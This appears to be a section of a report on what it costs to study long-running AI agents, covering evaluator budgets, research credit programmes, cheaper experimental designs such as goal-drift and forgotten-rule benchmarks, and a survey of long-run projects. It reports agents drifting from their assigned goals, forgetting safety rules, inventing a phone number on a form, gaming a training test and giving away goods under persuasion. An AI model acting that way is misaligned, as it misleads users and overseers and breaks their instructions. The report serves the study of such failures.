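The laboratory also has to check the runs. At the reading speed and wage assumed earlier, reading a tenth of each transcript from the $45,000 study would take one person about two years full-time and cost $198,000. A grader model would cost far less, but someone would still have to test it.

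Salaries also dominate the budgets of small nonprofits. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent audits of advanced models, had raised $7.5 million and was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff members, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

The target works out to about $929,000 per person, which probably covers more than one year and costs other than pay. At that rate, the $468,000 comparison would cost AVERI about as much as half a staff position. AVERI could pay for such a study, but it would then have fewer people to design it and interpret its results.

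Epoch AI, which ran the MirrorCode and Erdős experiments, lists a $600,000 grant for its "compute budget" in *Funders*. The grant came in July 2026 from Coefficient Giving, Epoch AI's largest donor. The repeated attempts on Erdős problems with GPT-6 Astra cost over $220,000, equal to more than a third of that grant. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving also gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in general support, which it can spend on staff or models.

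METR's funding has grown quickly. In October 2024 it received about $17 million of a $38 million award, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or roughly $15 million in total. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months.

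Commitments may be paid over several years, so the $71 million isn't an annual budget. It also has to fund risk assessments, investigations of incidents and tests of companies' monitoring systems. But the $468,000 comparison would take only about 0.7% of the total. METR wanted $5 million for each area of work in 2026, and the comparison would have taken about 9% of that.

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" from them for evaluations, research and engineering. It can therefore do more runs than its donations alone would pay for, but how many more is unknown because it does not give the value of the tokens.

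METR may find it harder to hire people than to pay for tokens. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that the main constraint on its research was hiring excellent researchers and engineers. Money was part of that problem, because AI companies were offering rapidly rising pay. In September 2026, Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reported her comment that METR was still struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised.

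A government institute depends less on donors. METR lists the UK's AISI among its funders, so AISI has enough money to support other evaluators. At the average price of AISI's own cyber runs, a 180-run study would cost about $1,800. AISI could very probably pay for the $45,000 comparison too. Whether it would spend ten times as much on a single question depends on what else the government wants it to test.

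### Which studies each group can afford

The table compares these budgets with the costs of the three studies. The budgets for the student and the university laboratory are the ones assumed above. The percentages cover only the runs, not staff time or checking.

| Group | Money it could use for runs | $500 pilot | $45,000 comparison | $468,000 comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student | $1,000 in free credit | Yes | No | No |
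| University laboratory | $60,000 over three years | Yes | Once, for 75% of the money | No |
| AVERI | Part of $7.5 million raised | Yes | Yes, for 0.6% of all its funds | Yes, for 6% of all its funds |
| Epoch AI | $600,000 compute grant, plus general support | Yes | Yes, for 7.5% of the compute grant | Yes, for 78% of the compute grant |
| METR | Part of about $71 million in commitments, plus free tokens | Yes | Yes, for less than 0.1% | Yes, for 0.7% |
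| AISI | Part of a public budget | Yes | Very probably | Possibly |

The largest gap is between the university laboratory and the nonprofits. A laboratory with five times the assumed budget would have $300,000 for model use and still could not afford the largest study. The nonprofits in the table can afford that study mainly because donors gave them millions for their work as a whole.

A university group could share the cost of a study with other groups. Eight laboratories with $60,000 each would have $480,000, which would cover the $468,000 comparison but leave only $12,000 for unusable runs and grading. Each laboratory would also have to spend three years' money on one question.

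### What free credits cover

OpenAI and Anthropic both give researchers API credits. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 through its Researcher Access Program, whose areas of interest include alignment, robustness and misuse. Applicants must have an active affiliation with a university or other research organisation, or apply as a nonprofit that does research, and they must be in a country where OpenAI offers its API.

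OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, successful applicants usually receive credits four to six weeks after the review is complete. Someone who applies just after one review could wait more than four months. The credits expire after 12 months, and a researcher who needs more has to apply again.

Anthropic's programme is quicker but narrower. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), the company reviews applications on the first Monday of each month and normally gives successful applicants $1,000, with larger amounts in rare cases. It accepts only work on safety and alignment topics it considers a high priority. It receives thousands of applications a month and does not reply to those it turns down, so a researcher can't count on the money when planning a study.

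A large group gains little from its size because Anthropic recommends that research programmes with many members apply through a single account and share the credits. If ten students share a standard award, each has $100, less than half the price of one gotree run.

Neither company's programme has a special rule for agents. Researchers can spend the credits on automated runs because scaffolds use the ordinary API, which the credits cover. But a new account's spending cap may slow them down. If OpenAI's $100 monthly cap for its lowest paid tier also applies to free credits, spending $1,000 would take ten of the twelve months.

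Both programmes cover safety research, but the companies' usual rules still apply. Anthropic does not exempt participants from its usage policy, even for red-teaming, in which researchers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It acts against an account when the rate of violations passes a threshold. A study of whether an agent forgets to ask before deleting files is unlikely to prompt such action, but one in which an agent attacks a simulated company network might. If Anthropic suspends the account on day 15 of a 19-day run, the researcher may lose the run as well as the remaining credit.

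Researchers who need an exemption have few options. A close collaborator of an Anthropic employee can ask the employee to start an internal approval process. Anthropic directs people who study jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) to a separate programme that rewards them for finding weaknesses. OpenAI invites safety researchers to appeal if they think it suspended their accounts by mistake.

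The credits also cover only publicly available models. Anthropic lets researchers use some retired models in special cases, at normal prices. A group may be able to repeat an old experiment on a retired model, but it can't count on getting permission.

### A subscription is not API credit

OpenAI's largest offer to academics is free ChatGPT access. In July 2026 it announced the offer for 100,000 researchers through 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). Each participant gets a year of access roughly equivalent to a $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro subscription and can invite four collaborators from the same institution. The first 10,000 researchers were due to start that summer. At the subscription price, a year is worth $2,400 per person, or $240 million for all 100,000.

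IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Free AI for 100,000 Scientists Is a Quiet Land Grab* reports that OpenAI selects faculty members and postdoctoral researchers for its free AI programme. A doctoral student would presumably have to join as a collaborator. The programme covers mathematics, engineering and the sciences, including computer science, but Axios notes that it isn't aimed at people who study AI itself.

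A subscription gives a person access to a finished product, within the company's usage limits. API credit lets the researcher's own software call the model. To study how compaction affects an agent's instructions, a researcher has to control when the scaffold compacts the history, save every prompt and reply, and repeat the run with one setting changed. A subscription offers much less of this control, even if it includes an agent. The $2,400 is also the price of a product, so a researcher can't spend it on tokens instead and run the gotree task nine times.

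The subscription can still save a safety researcher time, for instance in writing an experiment's software or analysing its results. R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* lists the Researcher Access Program separately as the source of API credits. Anyone who wants OpenAI to pay for automated runs would have to apply to that program, which has a $1,000 limit.

Public programmes such as the US National AI Research Resource mainly give researchers time on shared computers, which could provide the hardware an agent needs to train other models. In METR's NanoGPT experiment, where hardware was most of the expense, free computer time would have reduced the cost of a run from $10,000 to between $1,000 and $3,000. Researchers can also run open-weight models on these computers, but not Claude or GPT-6 Astra, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep those models' weights private.

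### Why a grant written a year ahead fits badly

A researcher applying for a grant has to estimate the cost of runs that may not start for a year. Given the range of prices for gotree runs, 180 of them could cost between $18,000 and $72,000. A pilot would narrow that range, but the laboratory may need the grant to pay for the pilot.

By the time a grant arrives, a laboratory may want to study a different model from the one it budgeted for. Suppose it asks for $45,000 to run GPT-5.6 Sol 180 times, 90 times under each of two conditions, and a year later wants to study the more expensive GPT-6 Astra. If Astra uses the same number of tokens per run, the grant pays for only 72 runs, or 36 per condition. Distinguishing a 10% violation rate from a 30% one takes about 60 runs per condition.

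The cost could also fall. If a newer model did the same work for a fifth of the price, the laboratory would need only $9,000. It might then have $36,000 left in its budget for model use but lack the money to pay someone to read the transcripts. Some funders let researchers move money between categories, but others require permission first.

Token spending is uneven too. A group may spend almost nothing on tokens during the months it takes to build a task, then use most of its budget within a few days when it starts all its runs in parallel. An annual allowance of $20,000 can't pay for a $45,000 study that has to run all at once, unless the group can carry money over from year to year. OpenAI's free credits expire after a year, so a group that receives them before its task is ready may lose some.

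General support avoids much of this problem, because an organisation can decide how to divide the money once it knows what the runs cost. METR and Epoch AI both receive large donations of this kind. Academic grants more often pay for a particular project, with a budget the researcher proposed in advance.

### What a company's credits do to independence

A company that provides credits has some influence over the research even if it never asks researchers to change their results. It chooses which topics and applicants to support, and its credits make its own models cheaper to study than its competitors'. A student with $1,000 in credits from Anthropic will probably study Claude, even if the question would be more interesting to ask about another company's agent.

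The researcher may also hope for more support later. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that small assessors can become financially dependent on the companies whose products they test. They cite research that found such incentives bias financial audits in favour of a client's management. Their main historical example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing the company's accounts.

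A $1,000 award is a much weaker incentive than millions in fees, and a researcher who spends it has no client to please, but the researcher may depend on it completely. METR can buy its own tokens and continue if a company refuses to renew its free ones, whereas a student's project may end if the company refuses the next application. The student would have no way to know whether an earlier critical result was the reason for the refusal.

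Nonprofits differ on whether to accept donations from AI company employees. METR takes no money from AI companies and now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, though Barnes had earlier said it would accept them within limits. AVERI accepts donations from employees of leading AI companies. According to The Decoder, Brundage told Fortune that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may well be true, but an employee could also hold shares in a company that AVERI criticises.

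Epoch AI does paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies, and invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. It discloses the larger engagements and says it seeks full editorial independence over anything it publishes. Disclosure lets readers account for a conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

Paying for tokens makes a group less dependent on an AI company, but the company still decides which models to sell, what its usage policy allows and whether to suspend an account. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship between AI companies and outside evaluators, who work without a uniform set of rules. Some of that imbalance comes from the companies' control over access to unreleased models and internal systems. Anthropic has given six METR researchers access close to that of its own employees and waived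 its right to block their reports, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, but evaluators with the lowest level of access still need its permission to publish.

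## Cheaper ways to study long-horizon behaviour and what each one misses

A group that can't afford dozens of long runs may still be able to study the same question by starting an agent partway through a task, testing it on a short history, simulating the passage of time, reading a single run closely, switching to a cheaper model, or reusing someone else's transcripts. Each method leaves out part of a long run, and that part may be what causes the behaviour.

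### Starting from a ready-made history

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift by putting agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The agent's instructions give it one goal, such as reducing the emissions of the companies it invests in. Each step is a trading quarter, in which the agent checks prices and buys or sells shares. It also receives emails and news articles that put pressure on it to pursue profit instead, but none of them contains an order to change its goal. In a harder version, the agent first pursues profit as a temporary goal for up to 64 quarters. It then has to notice that this phase is over and go back to cutting emissions.

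The drift score compares each run with a baseline run without pressure. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into low-emission companies in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. Each test used 20 random seeds, which varied the messages the agent received.

In 240 runs with a temporary goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift, even after more than 90,000 tokens of history. GPT-4o mini drifted after just 16 quarters. Even at this size, cost limited the experiment. Arike and colleagues measured only 10 quarters after the temporary goal ended, compared with 30 in the simpler version, because the harder version had more variations to run. They also note that agents were already producing millions of tokens on tasks that take a person an hour.

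One of their follow-up tests pointed to a cheaper design. They had GPT-4o mini continue from a history produced by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and vice versa. GPT-4o mini drifted less than it did after its own history, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made some purchases against its goal, though most of the differences were not statistically significant.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to newer models. Working alone for 30 steps, all of them kept to their goal of maximising profit, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then took a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted towards environmental investments, and had each newer model take over for 10 more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

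This design saves money because the researcher pays for the early steps only once. In the 200-step worked example with caching, 30 full runs cost about $340. Running the agent once for 190 steps and then continuing that history 30 times costs about $40. At 30 seconds per step, each continuation takes 5 minutes, compared with 100 minutes for a full run.

But 30 continuations of the same history are not independent runs. Menon and colleagues used a single GPT-4o-mini run for the takeover test, so their ten repeats show how models react to that run, which may be unusual. Continuing ten different histories three times each would cost about $140 and support a broader claim.

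Starting from a drifted history also doesn't measure how often drift begins. Suppose a model starts to drift in 1% of its runs and fails to recover in half of those. The takeover test would show a failure rate of 50%, but only 0.5% of all runs would drift and not recover. The 50% figure matters more when one agent takes over work from another.

The results also depend on the task. In a simulated emergency room, agents had to put insured patients first despite messages urging them to go by medical need. Of the models that took over from GPT-4o-mini in this setting, only Qwen3-235B drifted notably. Menon and colleagues suspect that the simpler choices made it easier to recover, but they did not test this.

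Researchers probably can't replace a real history with filler text. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, nearly all the drift scores fell well below those from real histories. Agents seemed to copy the pattern of their earlier actions, though Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

### Matched short tests of forgotten instructions

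*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCARBench, a benchmark built around failures like the one in Summer Yue's inbox. In each of its 103 scenarios, a user sets a task with a safety rule, talks to the agent about other, harmless matters, and then asks it to resume the task. Each scenario has four versions (412 in total), with a short or long conversation in between and with or without a reminder of the rule. A program checks the agent's actions and their results, so nobody has to read the transcripts.

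The matched versions help separate forgetting from lack of ability. Shen and colleagues count a strict failure only if, after a long conversation, the agent completes the task safely with a reminder and unsafely without one. The table shows how often agents completed tasks unsafely and how often this counted as a strict failure.

| Model | Short, no reminder | Long, reminder | Long, no reminder | Strict failures |
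|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% | 8.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% | 6.8% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% | 27.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9% | 17.5% | 25.0% | 8.5% |

Each model attempted every version five times, for a total of 2,060 runs per model. If a run takes five model calls, each with an 8,000-token prompt and a 400-token reply, it costs about $0.20 at the worked example's prices without caching. The whole set would then cost about $410 per model, less than two gotree runs.

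At that price, researchers can also afford to test remedies. Shen and colleagues tried a system that stores safety rules, repeats them when a related task resumes, and blocks actions that break them. GPT-5.5's strict failure rate fell from 11.5% to zero with this system, but the test had only 103 scenarios, so the true rate could still be nearly 3%.

The benchmark's weakness is that its long conversations contain only about 6,000 tokens. That is 3% of the prompt at the end of the 200-step example, and it fits easily in the context window. The results show that agents can forget a rule surprisingly early, but not how often they forget one after 200,000 tokens or after compaction has summarised the rule several times.

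The 11.5% is also an average over scenarios that probably differ a lot. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 6.4% to 17.1%, almost twice as wide as it would be for the same number of independent tests. This suggests that the same scenarios tended to fail each time, with a correlation of roughly 0.7 between repeats.

That affects predictions about longer use. Shen and colleagues prove that if the risk of a violation at each opportunity never falls below some minimum, the chance of at least one violation grows with repeated opportunities. With a minimum of 11.5% per task, that chance would be at least 91% over 20 tasks. But if GPT-5.5 nearly always forgets some rules and never forgets others, a user whose tasks involve only the rules it never forgets might never see a failure.

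### Somewhat longer tests

Researchers can also repeat a short test at a second length to see whether the result changes. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,072 generated scenarios in which a simulated user pressures an agent to do something unsafe, such as closing a building permit before a required fire inspection. The main tests allowed at most four turns, and the researchers repeated 180 of the scenarios with a limit of ten.

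The longer version still costs little, although ten steps need about three times as much input as four, using the token counts from the worked example. A sample of 180 scenarios is enough to detect a change of about 15 percentage points in the overall rate of unsafe behaviour. But the scenarios cover 16 kinds of risk, and about 11 scenarios for each is too few to tell which kinds get worse with more steps.

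One of those 16 categories is "long-horizon instability". In the main tests, agents behaved unsafely in more than 60% of its episodes, although none lasted longer than four turns. These failures may well be real, but a history of hundreds of steps can't have caused them.

The investment fund shows more clearly how testing a second length can change a conclusion. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini work through a temporary goal and then drift for 10 steps before another model took over. When the temporary phase lasted 16 steps, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash both recovered fully within 10 steps. When it lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 did so consistently. With only the 16-step test, the two models would have seemed equally robust.

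If a behaviour is more frequent in the longer of two tests, that is evidence that length matters. Finding no increase is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because both tests may end before the behaviour begins.

### Simulated time

When an experiment is slow because of delays in the outside world, researchers can simulate those delays. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has agents run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. An agent starts with $1 million and uses 34 tools to set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with customers. It can take any number of steps in each simulated week. Research takes days or weeks to pay off, and the effects of a bad decision may appear only later, when customers cancel.

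If an agent takes ten steps per simulated week at 30 seconds each, the 500 days take about six hours. With compaction and caching, the run costs about $40 at the worked example's prices. The same sequence of events would take well over a year at a real company.

These runs showed behaviour that a test of the first few weeks would have missed. Claude Opus 4.8 explored widely at first, then became more passive once it had built up cash. It gained more customers than Claude Fable 5 early on, but had none left by the middle of the simulation. Fable 5 had fewer customers but kept them, and continued to adjust its strategy late into the run. Even the best runs earned less than a simple rule-based program.

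However, the amount an agent does in a simulated day varies. If a model takes few steps per simulated week, 500 days may produce a shorter history than one afternoon of programming. Steps or tokens are therefore a better measure than days for researchers studying accumulated history.

Bankruptcy also ends a run early, so the evidence about late behaviour comes mainly from models that manage money well. And each model had only three runs, too few to show how common a pattern is.

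The simulator can introduce its own errors. CEO-Bench (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu) uses fixed rules for almost all outcomes because, in Vending-Bench, a supplier played by a language model could reward an agent's unrealistic promises. Fixed rules make results easier to interpret, but real customers don't follow them. CEO-Bench also scores agents on cash, which is weak evidence about safety. A safety researcher could add an instruction such as "ask before raising prices" and count how often the agent breaks it.

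### One run, read closely

A group can also spend its money on one realistic run and study it in detail. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues) introduces CRUX, a project in which 17 researchers plan to test agents regularly on long real-world tasks. In the first test, Claude Opus 4.6 used OpenClaw to build a breathing-exercise app and get it into Apple's App Store.

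The researchers give two prices for this test, $25 and about $1,000. The agent spent about $25 and 45 minutes building and submitting the app. It then checked every five minutes whether Apple had approved the app, which took ten days and about 2,880 checks. If the checks account for the other $975, each cost about $0.34, and checking once an hour at that price would have cost about $80. The team also spent eight hours and about $50 setting up the agent.

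Apple's form required a phone number, and the agent made one up instead of asking for the real one. A test that recorded only success or failure would have missed this, because the app passed review anyway. The team found the fake number only when it checked the records later. The agent also lost track of where to find its login details and needed help.

Like any single run, this one can't show how common a behaviour is or support a comparison between models. Other researchers also can't repeat it exactly, because websites and Apple's reviewers change.

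The team also told the agent it was being evaluated. This is reasonable in a test of ability, because an agent that publishes an app has shown it can do so whether or not it knows about the test. But in a safety study, an agent might follow its instructions more carefully because it knows someone is watching.

Close reading is most useful for finding behaviour worth measuring. If a researcher notices that an agent invented a phone number, they could write a short test in which an agent has to fill in a form with one detail missing, and run it 60 times for a few dollars.

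### Open-weight models

Researchers who run an open-weight model themselves can keep the same version for as long as they like, without a provider's token limits, but they have to pay for hardware. The EvalEval Coalition's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* assumes a price of $2.50 per hour for one Nvidia H100 chip. A server with eight of them would cost $20 an hour, or about $9,100 for 19 days.

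A single agent would leave most of that capacity unused. A 14-hour run on the server would cost $280, more than Opus 4.7's gotree run. If 20 agents shared the server without slowing each other down, each run would cost $14. The largest models need more than one such server. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, while eight H100s hold 640. A 4-billion-parameter model such as Qwen3.5-4B fits on an ordinary graphics card.

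Companies also host open-weight models and charge by the token, but this doesn't always save money. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, Potash (2026) paid for six models to play the same 68 games. Claude Opus 5 cost $66, while the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 cost $16 and $69. The companies that host GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 also refused some harmless Wikipedia paragraphs on politically sensitive subjects. Potash expects the same models would accept them on other servers.

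The main drawback is that results from open-weight models may not apply to the closed models people want to know about. The best open-weight models are weaker. Potash cites scores of 57.1 for Kimi K3 and 66 for Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. Researchers also can't correct for this difference by assuming that weaker models are always less safe.

In SCARBench, the small Qwen3.5-4B forgot rules more than twice as often as GPT-5.5. But Llama-3.1-8B had a lower strict failure rate than GPT-5.5, mainly because a strict failure counts only if the model can complete the task safely with a reminder, which Llama-3.1-8B rarely did. Someone who tested only Llama-3.1-8B could have underestimated the problem of forgotten rules in GPT-5.5.

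Open-weight models are safer substitutes when the question is about a method. A researcher testing whether a grader can find violations in long transcripts, or whether a scaffold saves its checkpoints correctly, can do most of the work with a cheap model. They can then pay for a few runs of the closed model to check that the method still works.

### Reusing published transcripts

Researchers can sometimes answer a new question from existing transcripts instead of new runs. Having a model read 180 transcripts as long as the gotree run's would cost about $1,600 at batch prices, compared with $45,000 to produce them. If a group had already published such transcripts, a student with $1,000 could have a model read more than half of them.

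The EvalEval Coalition argues that the field pays repeatedly for the same evaluations because groups publish scores without the details. Its Every Eval Ever project provides a shared format for evaluation records, and programs that check records and convert results from several popular testing tools into that format. The coalition claims that reusing each expensive result once would save more than all the methods for shrinking benchmarks combined. It gives no calculation, and the saving depends on whether a second group can use what the first one recorded.

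Long runs need fuller records than ordinary benchmarks. To study forgotten instructions, a researcher needs every prompt, tool result and compaction summary, as well as the scaffold's settings, not just the scores. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu have published the full record of every CEO-Bench run, and Potash has published the logs of every game.

Old transcripts can't show what would have happened under different conditions. A researcher can see that an agent broke a rule after compaction, but not whether a reminder would have prevented it. The group that ran the experiment also chose the task and the model, and the model may be out of date by the time someone else reads the transcripts.

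Published transcripts can still lower the cost of new experiments by providing ready-made histories. A researcher could take ten published runs, stop each one just before a compaction, and continue it with and without a reminder. If the agent's working files are also available, the researcher pays only for the last few steps.

### What a lone researcher did with $363

Potash's study is a good example of what someone without funding can do. In each game, one copy of a model sees between 4 and 1,024 Wikipedia paragraphs and must work out which one a second copy holds. The first copy can ask just enough yes-or-no questions to find the answer if each one halves the possibilities, which means ten questions for 1,024 paragraphs. Six models played 408 games, which cost $363 in September 2026. Pilots and discarded games cost about $68 more.

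Each model's runs took between 3.6 and 25.3 hours, and Potash says the experiment was limited by time rather than money. More funding would not have made Grok 4.6 reason faster, though running more games in parallel might have shortened the wait.

Low costs also made mistakes affordable. Potash's software did not recognise Google's label for replies that reach their length limit, so it treated unfinished reasoning as moves. This affected 33 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 68 games, including all eight with 1,024 paragraphs, which Gemini lost. When Potash repeated those eight with a lower reasoning setting, Gemini won six. The discarded games had cost about $47, whereas 68 runs at the price of the gotree run would have cost about $17,000.

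The study also fitted the earlier formula for accumulating errors, in which every round has the same probability p of success. Potash estimated p at 0.928 for the five best models. At that rate, a model wins half its games when they last about nine rounds, and it would need a p of 0.986 to win half its 50-round games.

The fit is weaker than it looks. With a p of 0.928, the formula predicts that the models win 47% of ten-round games, but they won 55%. Potash's curve comes closer because its starting height can also be adjusted, but this leads it to predict an impossible win rate of 101% for the shortest games. Potash's abstract reports a test of whether errors are independent, but its results section says there was no such test.

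We would learn little about days of work from even a perfect fit. The largest game takes 21 model calls, with no tools, files or compaction. The software gives the questioner all the paragraphs again at every round, so the questioner never has to rely on a summary. The questioner also can't discover that an earlier answer was wrong, and one wrong answer usually loses the game.

An agent that writes software can run its code, notice a mistake and fix it. If every step had a 7% chance of ruining the task, an agent would almost never get through 900 steps, yet agents complete programming tasks that take hundreds of steps. Long tasks also allow failures that can't occur in the game, such as an agent that stops trying or loses an instruction during compaction.

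### Can short runs predict long ones?

We don't yet know whether researchers can predict behaviour in long runs from short or cheap ones. SCARBench found a rise in unsafe completions that its short test did not predict. Among the five larger models, Qwen-3.6 had the highest rate of unsafe completions after short conversations without a reminder, while GPT-5.5's rate was only 1%. After long conversations, GPT-5.5 had the highest rate of the five, at 12.4%. The differences between the five models at that length could be due to chance, but GPT-5.5's own rise is too large for that, and it took only about 6,000 tokens of conversation.

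An experiment could directly test how well short runs predict long ones. Suppose researchers give an agent a task with a standing rule that a program can check, such as never editing files in a certain folder. They run it 300 times for 200 steps each and record when it first breaks the rule. If 29 runs contain a violation, the chance of a first violation is about 0.05% per step. If that chance stays constant, about 63% of 2,000-step runs should contain a violation. With sampling error in the short runs, the prediction ranges from about 47% to 75%.

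The researchers publish this prediction and then run the agent 60 times for 2,000 steps each. They should see a violation in about 28 to 45 runs, plus or minus some further chance variation. If they see 57, the risk must rise as the run goes on. If they see 12, perhaps a few runs go wrong early and the rest are safe.

If most violations come soon after compaction, researchers could force a compaction early in a short run and see whether the violation rate matches that of the long runs. They could also save the histories of some long runs at step 1,800 and have both the original model and a different one continue them. If the original model breaks the rule as often as it did in the full runs but the other model does not, researchers should avoid using other models' histories to estimate how often a behaviour occurs.

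With caching and a compaction every 200 steps, the short runs would cost about $3,400 and the long ones about $6,800. At 30 seconds per step, a long run would take about 17 hours. Researchers also want to know whether short tests rank models correctly, which requires testing several models. Testing six at similar prices would cost about $61,000, slightly more than the university laboratory in the earlier example can spend on models in three years. The answer would still apply only to one task and one rule, at 2,000 steps.

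## Who studies long-running agents now, and which questions they choose

Frontier laboratories, software companies, nonprofits, universities and a government institute have all published work on long agent runs since early 2025. Most of it measures how much an agent can achieve, and much less is designed to study how the agent behaves during the run, which is usually what safety researchers want to know.

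### Who has published long runs

The table below lists 18 projects. The first ten come from a survey that Kapoor and colleagues published alongside CRUX, their App Store test. The other eight are CRUX itself, five projects by universities, evaluators and other researchers, and two more from the laboratories. In one of those two, nine Claude agents spent a total of 800 hours on an open problem in safety research, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

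This list is not exhaustive, because it does not come from a systematic search. A project is labelled "capability" if its main question was what the agent could achieve, and "behaviour" if its main question was how the agent acted. A dash means the detail is unknown.

| Project | Who ran it | Model or agent | Length | Runs | Cost and funding | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Plays Pokémon | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Weeks | 1 | Not disclosed | Capability |
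| AI Village | AI Digest | Several | Months | Continuing | About $50,000 a year | Both |
| Project Vend (a small shop) | Anthropic, Andon Labs | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then newer models | Weeks | 2 phases, with a third under way | Not disclosed | Both |
| Web browser | Cursor | GPT-5.2 | 1 week | 1, with hundreds of agents | $10,000 to $50,000 | Capability |
| C compiler | Anthropic | Claude | 2 weeks | 1, with several agents | About $20,000 | Capability |
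| Office tasks | Epoch AI | Claude Code, ChatGPT Atlas | Hours | 3 tasks | Subscriptions | Capability |
| Design tool | OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Codex | 25 hours | 1 | About $200 | Capability |
| Next.js rebuild | Cloudflare | Claude | About 1 week | 1 | About $1,100 | Capability |
| Training a computer | Papailiopoulos and colleagues | Claude Code, Codex | Hours to days | A few | Subscriptions | Capability |
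| Nanochat tuning | Andrej Karpathy | – | Days | 1 or 2 | Under $100 | Capability |
| Safety research by agents | Anthropic | Claude | 800 hours in total | 9 agents | About $18,000 | Capability |
| CRUX | Kapoor and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 days | 1 | About $1,000 | Capability |
| MirrorCode | Epoch AI, METR | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and others | Up to 19 days | 3 per task on the leaderboard | Up to $2,600 a run; METR grant | Capability |
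| FrontierMath Erdős | Adamczewski and Bloom | GPT-6 Astra and four others | Up to 84 hours for a success | 340 official attempts, plus extras | Over $220,000 for Astra | Capability |
| ResearchGym | Garikaparthi and colleagues | GPT-5 | 12 to 24 hours | 15 | – | Capability |
| Large-budget tests | AISI | 11 models on cyber tasks | Over 100 million tokens in some runs | – | UK government | Capability |
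| Image-recognition research | Safdar and Saadeldin | One frontier model | 10 weeks | 1 | 2,400 GPU-hours | Behaviour |
| Internal use of a long-horizon model | OpenAI | Unreleased model | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Behaviour |

AISI reports tokens rather than hours. At the pace of the earlier worked example, 100 million tokens take about 7.6 hours.

MirrorCode is the only project here with a known outside grant. Companies presumably paid for the runs on their own models. Kapoor and colleagues found no clear link between what these projects cost and how hard the tasks were.

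Fourteen of the 18 projects mainly measured capability, two mainly studied behaviour, and two looked at both. The list exaggerates this imbalance because Kapoor and colleagues were looking for evaluations of capability. Among the other eight, the split is still six to two, but that is a very small sample.

Runs that test what agents can do can also reveal how they behave. Papailiopoulos and colleagues asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to train a model to act as a general-purpose computer. Both agents gamed the test when working without human help, but Claude Code succeeded when a person guided it. In Project Vend, newspaper staff persuaded Anthropic's shop agent to give away goods.

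Other researchers often lack the records they need to look more closely. According to Kapoor and colleagues, almost every published project of this kind lacks at least one of four things: a clear statement of what it measured, a record of when people stepped in, public logs, and an account of its costs alongside its results. A safety researcher needs at least the logs and the record of human help to tell whether a run stayed on track by itself or only because someone kept correcting it.

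### A behaviour study from a university

In a ten-week project at University College Dublin, Safdar and Saadeldin studied how an agent behaves when it chooses its own research experiments. After each experiment, the agent kept its change if the results improved and reversed it if they didn't.

The agent's first idea produced about 80% of its total gain on the first dataset. Later it tried 29 ideas, only six of which helped, and it didn't recognise that it had run out of useful variations. Near the end of the project, its notes included a plan to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but on the next turn it proposed another small variation on the same design. Anyone monitoring only its stated plans would have wrongly expected a change of direction.

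Safdar and Saadeldin think their own rules caused most of this caution. An agent that has to discard every change that doesn't immediately help can't combine two ideas that fail separately but might work together. When they gave the agent access to research papers and more freedom to edit code, the share of its ideas that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, with the same underlying model.

They also rewrote the agent's instructions at that point, so they can't say which change mattered most, and they had only one run. Still, the jump suggests that researchers studying goal drift or rule-breaking could mistake an effect of the scaffold for a tendency of the model.

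### What laboratories have that outsiders lack

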